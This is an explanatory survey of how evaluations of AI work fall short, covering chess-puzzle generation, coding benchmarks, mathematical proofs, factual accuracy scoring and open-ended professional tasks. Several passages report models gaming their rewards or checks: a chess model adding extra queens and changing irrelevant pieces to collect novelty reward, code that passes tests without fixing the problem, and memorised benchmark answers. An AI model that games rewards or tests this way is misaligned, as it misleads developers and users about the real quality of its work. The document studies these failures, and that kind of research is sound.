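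Feng and colleagues added filters that rewarded a position only if it differed enough from earlier ones. When they compared only the arrangement of the pieces, the model changed irrelevant pieces and kept the same solution. So they also compared the solutions, and they gave no reward to positions that were too predictable to the model. With all these filters, training remained stable for about 5,000 steps.

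The model also raised its reward by adding more pieces of a kind than a player starts with, such as a second white queen or a third black knight. These positions can be legal, because a pawn that reaches the far end of the board can become another piece, but they rarely occur in real games. More than 30% of the model's positions had such extra pieces. The share fell to about 5% after the researchers stopped rewarding these positions. A penalty for differing too much from the original model's output also helped keep the positions realistic.

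The measure of surprise also had a fault. In some positions, the losing side could give a series of pointless checks, which made the solution harder for an engine to find but no more interesting to a person.

These faults affected the variety, realism and interest of the puzzles. Feng and colleagues don't describe a comparable way around the uniqueness test. The engine was good at checking whether a solution worked, but the rest of the reward only approximated what people like about puzzles, and the model learned to exploit the difference during training.

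### What chess experts thought

Eight strong players rated 40 puzzles, ten from each source, on a scale from 0 to 3. The puzzles were not grouped by source, and all 40 had passed both engine tests.

| Source of the puzzles | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Trained model, selected automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
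| AI-generated, selected by people | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 |

Feng and colleagues' claim that experts rated their puzzles as more creative, enjoyable and counter-intuitive than those in books is true only of the hand-picked puzzles in the last row. To find these, the researchers generated about 4 million positions by several methods, sorted them by theme and score, and had experienced players choose a few from the top 50 for each theme. The automatically selected puzzles received lower ratings than the book puzzles on all four measures, but higher ratings than the Lichess puzzles on every measure except realism. Even the hand-picked puzzles' lead over the book puzzles in creativity and counter-intuitiveness was small compared with the spread of the ratings.

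A puzzle can be sound and difficult without being creative. All the puzzles met the same minimum standard, yet their average creativity ranged from 1.70 to 2.48 depending on the source. The players who reviewed the highest-scoring positions complained about long calculations, very long checkmates and too many exchanges of pieces.

*Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025) describes a further review by two grandmasters and an International Master for chess compositions. They praised the collection, but the researchers had asked them to choose their favourites from puzzles that other players had already selected. According to the review, very strong players often disagree about how creative a puzzle is. Nothing can settle that disagreement the way an engine can settle whether a solution works.

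### Did surprise come at the expense of soundness?

Selkee and colleagues trained a different kind of model, which can generate a puzzle on a requested theme. They used reinforcement learning in two runs, which had very different results.

| Model | Positions with a unique solution | Share of those that were counter-intuitive | Positions that passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 43.69% | 0.93% | 0.41% |
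| Version 1 | 38.02% | 2.23% | 0.85% |
| Version 2 | 66.15% | 0.36% | 0.23% |

Version 1 produced more surprising puzzles but fewer sound ones than version 2, even though unsound puzzles earned no positive reward in either version. If a position had a unique solution and passed the other filters, its reward in version 1 was 10c, or zero if c was negative. In version 2, it was 1 + 20c. The extra 1 gave an ordinary sound puzzle a much larger reward.

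To see how this could affect training, suppose a model can choose between two styles. Cautious positions have a unique solution 60% of the time and a surprise score of 0.01. Ambitious positions have a unique solution only 20% of the time, but their score is 0.1. Leaving aside the other filters and the penalty for illegal positions, the average rewards are:

| Style | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
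| Cautious | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 |
| Ambitious | 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20 | 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.60 |

Version 1 favours the ambitious style, even though that style fails four times out of five, and version 2 favours the cautious one. A reward that gives nothing for wrong answers can therefore still make a model less reliable, if rare successes are rewarded highly enough.

The real runs differed in several other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole result. In version 2, the researchers specified parts of the winning move in advance and rewarded only positions where that move was best. They also sampled themes from a more varied list, required more variety in the opponent's replies and used much weaker penalties for straying from the original model. They used version 1 as it was after 3,500 training steps, because the variety of its positions soon began to collapse, and version 2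 after 20,000. Two runs that differed only in the reward would be a fairer test. Feng's results also suggest that more surprise doesn't have to mean less uniqueness, since surprise increased greatly while uniqueness hardly changed.

### What a correctness requirement can and cannot do

Chess suggests that evaluations valuing originality or surprise should give credit for them only when the answer is correct. In the best-of-n calculation, the judge added showiness to correctness, so enough showiness could make up for a wrong answer. Under Feng's reward, surprise cannot make up for an unsound solution.

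The details of the reward still matter. Under version 2, a sound puzzle whose solution is an obvious queen capture can receive a reward of about −0.7, lower than the zero for an unsound puzzle. Version 1 avoids this by keeping the reward for a sound puzzle at zero or above.

The rule also depends on a checker that is nearly always right. Stockfish bases its evaluation on a search of limited length, and Feng and colleagues found positions where the evaluation changed after a few more seconds. Such cases are a small problem in chess because anyone can let the engine run longer.

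A more serious limit is that the engine checks the move but not the reasons for it. Suppose a commentator recommends 6. Nxe5 in the opening trap because Black "has to take the queen" and will be checkmated. The explanation is false, since Black can take the knight instead and lose only a pawn, but the move is good, so an engine would still give it full marks.

Programs can check some parts of an explanation, but they can easily misidentify a move's purpose. Feng and colleagues wrote one to detect attacking withdrawals, where a piece retreats to prepare an attack. It initially flagged a rook that had retreated only to prevent checkmate. They corrected that error but could not find a way to define when a retreat was central to the puzzle rather than incidental.

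*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) similarly takes its right answers from Stockfish when a language model has to evaluate a position, and from human experts' commentary when the model has to identify the best comment on a position. The model chooses from a list of comments rather than writing its own, so even this task doesn't show how to score an original explanation.

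## Code, proofs and factual questions: what automatic checks miss

A chess engine can test almost everything that matters about a move because the rules settle which moves win. Other automatic checks cover less. A test suite runs a program on a limited set of inputs, an answer key covers only final answers, and a proof assistant checks a theorem's logic once someone has translated the theorem into code. These checks can pass seriously flawed work and reject correct work.

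### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project's code, known as a pull request. The project's maintainers review it and merge it into the official version if they accept it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, compares the standard for merging with passing tests in its *Research Update* (2025). It took 18 tasks that developers had already completed in two large open-source projects and gave them to an agent, a program that let Claude 3.7 Sonnet edit files and run commands. METR then ran the developers' own tests, which the agent had not seen, on the agent's code.

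One task was to write a function that extracts a section of a text without splitting an emoji, which a computer may store as several characters. The developer wrote 26 tests. One gives the function a tulip, a slice of pizza and a pointing hand, and checks that it returns the pizza when asked for the second symbol. Others use an empty text or count positions from the end. Tests like these show whether the function returns the right symbols, but not whether it is adequately documented or easy for another programmer to modify.

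The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and found none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the review is weaker evidence against the tests than 15 rejections would suggest.

| Fault | Among the 11 that failed the tests | Among the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
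| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems, such as verbose or fragile code | 64% | 2 of 4 |

Except for the one in the first row, the faults were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four pieces of code that passed. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours to do a whole task.

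A larger comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models released in 2024 and 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written the code.

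Maintainers also disagree about good code written by people. To measure this, METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged in the past, and they accepted only about 68%. METR therefore adjusted each model's result:

adjusted merge rate = share of tasks with a mergeable solution / 0.68

With this adjustment, a model with mergeable solutions to 34% of the tasks would score 50%. Even so, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

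Maintainers may have recognised changes from their own project's history, which would make them rate the human code too highly. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The models had only one attempt, while human developers can usually revise their code after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it suspects that better instructions would remove many of the problems.

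Some of the rejected code passed the tests but did not fix the reported problem, or fixed it and broke something else. Other rejected code worked but was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but much of the additional code was too low in quality to merge. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

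Tests neither reward nor penalize showiness, such as padding a program with needless functions, as long as the program still works. A developer who trains a model only to pass tests therefore can't teach it to write code that people can maintain. In Wen's programming experiment, a reward based on two easy tests led to less readable programs.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by filtering an older benchmark. Each problem comes with tests from the human fix, and a model's solution has to pass all of them. These tests may check for details that matter only to the original developer's version. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

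They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One problem asked for a diagram-drawing tool to show the types of variables, and its tests looked for a function called "get_annotation". The problem description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that was not in the description. For example, one human fix solved three problems with a mathematical function, but the description included only one. Models often solved that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

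The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of the problems were flawed. METR's maintainers also looked at 31 solutions that had failed the tests, and found valid solutions to only one of the 27 problems. This may still be consistent with OpenAI's result, because much of the code that a flawed test rejects may be wrong anyway, and a sample of 27 is too small to rule out a much higher rate.

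A test that depends on an unstated detail can also reward a model whose training data included the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the setting might have appeared in a particular version of the software. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of the benchmark's descriptions or fixes from memory. These problems favour models that have memorised more of the answers, whereas problems that every model fails lower all the scores without changing the ranking.

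OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and researchers found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

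The errors went in both directions. Engineers' most common reason for labelling a task broken was that its tests let incomplete solutions pass. They found this in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the other review. Models also seem to have passed many broken tasks. The best score was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but the review that found fewer faults left only 531 sound ones, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 tasks that the review judged broken. It may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed the missing requirements or remembered them.

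Models also sometimes pass tests without solving the task at all, as Reiter, in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, discusses.

### Three ways to grade mathematics

A mathematics benchmark can check a model's final answer, have a person read its proof, or require a formal proof that a computer can check. Each method can miss different mistakes.

| Method | What a pass shows | What may still be wrong |
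|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The answer agrees with the key | The reasoning |
| Written proof | The reader found no serious error | Errors the reader missed |
| Formal proof | Each step follows from the formal definitions and assumptions | The translation of the original problem |

Final answers are the easiest to grade, but bad reasoning can lead to a correct answer. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 26/63 into 2/3, which is wrong. The first calculation would get full marks if graded against an answer key, even though the method almost never works.

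A program that checks final answers by looking for "1.5" may reject "3/2", so many benchmarks use a language model to judge whether two answers are equivalent. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, cite evidence that such judges sometimes accept long wrong answers to mathematical problems. A benchmark with an answer key can therefore still reward length.

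Requiring a proof exposes the reasoning, but someone has to judge it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the company's attempts at ten research problems from First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians, and notes that correctness in these specialised fields is hard to establish without expert review.

A wrong proof can contain a lot of correct work. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so a writer claiming that it is always prime could present forty correct calculations as evidence. But when n is 40, the result is 1,681, or 41 × 41. A hurried reader might be impressed by the forty examples, but no number of examples can prove a claim about every whole number.

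To use Lean, the best-known tool for formal proofs, a person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's programming language. The program, rather than a reader, then checks whether each step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. It would reject the forty examples because they don't cover every n. It would also reject the kind of gap that an informal proof sometimes covers with the word "clearly".

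The remaining weak point is the theorem's translation into code. Lean's basic whole numbers, for example, stop at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this while writing a theorem about subtraction may prove something different from what they intended. Lean would still accept the proof, and a mathematician would have to notice the mismatch. But reading one statement closely is usually far less work than checking a long proof, so the reader has far fewer chances to make a mistake.

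### Formalised and unformalised results

In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results by an internal version of its model Astra. People worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. The document has 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), so without the Lean proofs a reader would have had a great deal to check.

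According to Scientific American, mathematicians still found that two of the paper's most exciting results used ideas from recent research without properly citing them. OpenAI had claimed that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least ten years, which made them look more impressive. Lean can't check that claim because it concerns the history of the problems.

On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger collection from another unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. This time, only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors,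 and it plans to add more Lean proofs as they become available, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

OpenAI made the first corrections within a day, on 7 October, withdrawing three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revising 14 others, which left 719. Techno-Science does not say whether the three had Lean proofs. If they did, the sign error must have been in the written version or the translation, since Lean would have rejected a formal proof that contained it.

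Reports differ on what outside mathematicians have confirmed. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says an advisory group that OpenAI consulted confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group has not endorsed them. The second account fits better with OpenAI's own warning about errors.

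Formal checking matters more when someone selects results from a model's attempts at many hard problems, because a careful reader's few errors can make up a large share of the accepted proofs. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are correct, and a reader accepts 95% of the correct proofs and 5% of the wrong ones. The reader accepts 95 correct proofs and 45 wrong ones, so about a third of the accepted proofs are wrong. If the problems are harder and only 20 proofs are correct, an equally careful reader accepts 19 correct proofs and 49 wrong ones, so most of the accepted proofs are wrong. These numbers are invented and do not estimate the error rate in OpenAI's collection.

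A Lean proof also doesn't show how a model found the result. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single AI agent, but it did not publish the prompts. According to Engadget, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told the magazine that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. The theorem may be true even if OpenAI has overstated how easily the model proved it.

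### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Grading short factual questions against an answer key is a problem when a model lacks the information to answer. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's described an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none expressed uncertainty.

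Kalai and colleagues trace such inventions partly to how language models first learn. A model can learn spelling from millions of examples, but no pattern lets it work out a stranger's birthday. In a simplified setting, they prove that after this initial training, the share of such facts a model gets wrong is at least about the share that appeared exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appeared only once, the model should invent answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

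Further training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But an ordinary accuracy score gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Declining to answer scores 0, so a guess raises the expected score if it has any chance of being right. A guess with a 2% chance of being right will still give the user a false answer 49 times out of 50.

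Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Remeli and Hardt also used:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini's accuracy was nearly five points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When it answered, it was right 21% of the time, against 43% for GPT-5-mini. Kalai and colleagues then told both models to make their best guess whenever they were unsure. GPT-5-mini answered almost every question, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. It had scored lower in the first test because it was willing to decline questions, not because it knew less.

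An accuracy score rewards a model for giving a definite answer even when it has no good reason to give one. The score doesn't have to reward a confident tone, since it can give "I think it was 1847" the same credit as "1847". The result is still a form of showiness, because the reader sees more confidence than the model's knowledge justifies. A human or AI judge that also marks down hedging, as the reward models in Fein's tests did, would further encourage this overconfidence.

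Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was small. Its AI judges score answers from 1 to 10, with 3 or 4 for unhelpful answers and 5 or 6 for fair ones that may contain factual errors or inventions. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer with made-up facts. SWE-bench, another of the ten, gives a faulty fix the same score as an admission that the model couldn't fix the problem.

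### Making wrong answers cost something

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one from human exams. A correct answer still earns 1 point and declining earns 0, but a wrong answer loses

L = t / (1 − t)

Here t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. The expected score for answering is now

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and adding pt to both sides leaves p > t, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is greater than t.

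At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

A penalty of more than about 0.08 points per wrong answer would put OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ahead of its o4-mini, based on their original answers. With a 1-point penalty, GPT-5-mini would average −0.05 points and o4-mini −0.56. Both would have scored higher by never answering, although nobody had told them about the penalty.

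Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it. They call this an open rubric, as opposed to a closed one, which leaves the scoring rule unstated. To see which kind of rubric would encourage developers to reduce false answers, they tested a simple remedy on four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and declined if its two answers were inconsistent. The table gives the average score per question without and with this check.

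| Model | No penalty, closed | 1-point penalty, closed | No penalty, open | 1-point penalty, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

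The check removed many wrong answers, but it also removed some correct ones, which lowered every model's accuracy (first column). A developer who cared only about accuracy would not use it. With an open rubric, the check raised every score.

The second column suggests that the penalty accounted for much of the gain, since the check also helped when the models didn't know about the penalty. The gains in the third column come from a different step. Without a penalty, the models have no reason to decline to answer, so the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model chose the better of its two answers. The third column therefore doesn't show that the original check no longer lowers accuracy when the penalty is removed.

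Without any check, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models remained overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, even though they had been told the rule and could have scored zero by declining every question. A model can use the rule to decide when to answer only if it can estimate its own chance of being right. If it estimates a 90% chance but is right only 60% of the time, it will lose an average of 0.6 points per answer at a penalty of 3.

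### Limits of the penalty

The right confidence threshold t depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing an acronym does less harm than giving the wrong capacity for a lift. They cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. This score sets t at 0.5 for every question, which may be too high for a pub quiz and too low for a drug dose.

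People also rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something, so Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use. A closed test with suitable penalties could also measure whether a model can work out how serious a mistake would be, while an open test gives it that information.

Grading each response as correct, wrong or no answer suits questions with one short answer. It leaves no room for "probably 1847, but check", which may be more useful than a flat answer or none. A long reply may mix right, wrong and suitably cautious claims, so an evaluator would have to separate them before applying the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want future evaluations to account for hedged wording.

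The experiment also tested only whether a scoring rule would make an existing remedy look worthwhile. It didn't test what happens when developers train models under that rule. A model might learn to decline when the question states a penalty for wrong answers and keep guessing when it doesn't.

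## Open-ended work without an answer key

No program can check most of a market analysis, a legal memo or a research proposal, and the mistakes can be anywhere. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, includes a task that asks for a one-page plan of a touring band's stage. The plan needs icons for the equipment and numbered lists of inputs and outputs, with the front of the stage at the bottom of the page. Anyone can see whether the icons are neat, but it takes some knowledge to notice that "stage right" belongs on the left of the page, because the sides of a stage are named from the view of a performer facing the audience. A mirrored plan would look just as professional, and the crew might not discover the mistake until they were setting up for a show.

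Scattered errors are hard to find even for a judge who checks facts. Suppose two reports each make 100 factual claims, and one contains two errors while the other contains five. A judge has time to check ten randomly chosen claims in each. The judge will find more errors in the worse report about 35% of the time and in the better report about 11% of the time. In the other 53% or so, the judge will find the same number in both, usually none, and will have to choose on some other basis, such as presentation.

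Checking every claim may not settle how good the work is. Experts can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which risks matter or how much detail a client needs. The best evidence often comes months later, when the client has acted on the advice or a laboratory has run the proposed experiment, so a judge who scores the work before then is partly predicting how it will turn out.

### How professionals compare professional documents

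*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark for this kind of work, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or slide deck that a professional produced in response. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

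For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with a model's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, far longer than Hosking's crowdworkers spent. The outputs could still reveal their source, because Claude models often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Patwardhan and colleagues also measured how often two experts agreed. An expert's verdict, H, is 1 for the model's work, 0 for the professional's and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two experts is the average of

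1 − |H₁ − H₂|

The result was 71%. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

To see what 71% could mean, suppose that one piece of work in each pair really is better, that nobody declares a tie and that each expert independently picks the better one with probability p. Two experts then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

This gives p ≈ 0.82. On the same assumptions, the automated grader would be right about 75% of the time. But experts can also agree because they have similar tastes. If both prefer better-looking slides, they will agree more often whether or not the numbers on the slides are correct.

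Graders will also often agree by chance when one side nearly always wins. GPT-4o's work beat the professionals' only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders who independently voted at random, choosing the model at that rate, would agree 78% of the time.

### The polished model and the accurate one

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original test. Experts rated 47.6% of its work at least as good as the professional's. The figure for GPT-5 was 38.8%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*, which calls both figures wins although they include ties.

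Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude excelled at aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 at accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude's losses came most often from failing to follow instructions, and GPT-5's mainly from formatting errors. Claude led on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 came first, though the plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations than the other tasks.

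Black squares appeared in over half of GPT-5's PDFs, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. A client can't use a slide with half the text cut off, however good the figures are. The experts therefore had good reason to mark GPT-5 down, and their lower marks don't show that they valued polish over accuracy.

Those errors were also easy to reduce. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn every page into an image, look at it and fix whatever was unreadable. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. The researchers also told GPT-5 to compare its work with the request, so better formatting may not account for the whole gain. Still, most of the instructions were about layout, and the gain was more than half of GPT-5's gap to Claude.

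A win rate also hides how bad the losses are. Other experts looked again at the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost:

- They rated about 29% of its losing work bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic cases, about 3%, were harmful or dangerously wrong, like a mistaken diagnosis.
- In 23% of cases they disagreed with the first expert and preferred GPT-5's work.
- They found most of the rest acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

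If GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, just under 2% of all its work was catastrophic by this count. The true share could be higher because nobody reviewed the winning work a second time, so any dangerous error that good presentation hid from the first expert would have been missed.

### Later results from AI judges

Newer models' work on these tasks has mostly been judged by AI. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the 220-task set, in which AI models compare the submissions, which are then rated with a chess-style system. According to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 version placed human experts at about 1000 points and replaced a single judge with a panel of three. The current version fixes its scale to an open model instead, so its scores may not be comparable with that human score. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points,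 followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each score has a margin of about 26 points either way, so their order is uncertain.

A single rating can't show whether a model leads because of its analysis or its layout. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, which has 91 tasks from four simulated business projects, scores each submission separately on meeting specific requirements, quality of analysis and presentation.

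Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra met more requirements and produced better analysis than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored lower for presentation. Astra's combined rating was about 90 points higher than Sol's. But on GDPval-AA, where judges give only an overall preference, Astra's rating was about 45 points lower. On the usual scale, that means Sol would win about 56% of their direct comparisons.

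The judges may have preferred Sol's better-looking work even though Astra's was more accurate. But Astra averaged 24 steps per task on GDPval-AA, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have done less work on those tasks. Because the benchmarks use different tasks, only scoring the same submissions separately for accuracy and appearance could show which explanation is right.

Even the requirement scores partly depend on appearance. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes the instructions for the AI judges that check AA-Briefcase requirements. These judges see the submission but not the files it cites, so they have to assess a citation by whether it is present, specific and well formed. An invented reference in the right format could therefore pass.

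### Research ideas before and after the experiments

A research idea can sound excellent but turn out poorly when someone tries it. In an earlier study, reviewers rated ideas from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human experts. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the AI agent's ideas also led to better research.

They recruited 43 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the AI agent. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and they spent an average of 103 hours on it. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the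 finished projects from 1 to 10.

| Score | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas led on all four measures before the experiments and trailed on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. The difference was largest for excitement, followed closely by effectiveness. Reviewers could only predict effectiveness at first, but could later judge it from results.

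It is less certain that the AI ideas were worse in the end. When Si and colleagues averaged the reviews of each idea into one score, none of the final differences was statistically significant. When they counted every review separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. But each project had four or five reviews, and several reviews of one project provide little evidence about other ideas from the same source.

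Unequal effort might explain part of the drop, because researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one. However, reviewers scored both groups nearly the same on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. The rule against changing the method may matter more, because researchers would normally repair a flaw they found in a promising idea. The study may therefore underrate good ideas with a faulty detail. The AI ideas also came from a 2024 model, and newer models may propose more workable ones.

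The first scores were also poor predictors of which individual ideas would succeed. Most correlated only weakly with the final scores. For the excitement of AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative, so the proposals that excited reviewers most tended to become the less exciting projects. With only 24 AI ideas, this could be chance. If it holds more widely, a laboratory that funded only the most exciting AI proposals would do worse than one that chose among them at random. The same happens in the best-of-n calculation when the judge's favourites tend to be less correct.

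### Two papers by AI agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a research question and left the ideas, experiments and writing to them. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when tables of data no longer resemble those a model can handle reliably.

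For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to powerful processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They rejected both, giving the first a score of 2 out of 6 and the second a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem themselves. Their main weakness was judgement. They started with hypotheses much like the original authors' but dropped the ambitious ones after small tests, often on data they had made up or picked by hand, and then presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, a conclusion the reviewer called "a huge leap".

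Neither paper was showy. The reviewers scored them 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity, even after Kirgis and colleagues had asked the agents to make the writing more accessible. The paper on personas had no figures in its main text, while the human version had 15. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had started with more marketable claims but dropped them when the evidence went against them.

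The experiment therefore can't show whether a polished paper with the same flaws would have fooled the experts. It does complicate the earlier evidence that reward models are biased against hedging, because caution can make a paper more honest but also harder to assess. One human expert complained that heavy hedging often obscured what the agent had done.

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors estimated the chance of a weak acceptance or better, and their median estimate was 30%. If each paper independently had that chance, both would fail 49% of the time. Even if agents succeeded on three-quarters of such questions, they would fail on two randomly chosen ones about 6% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question.

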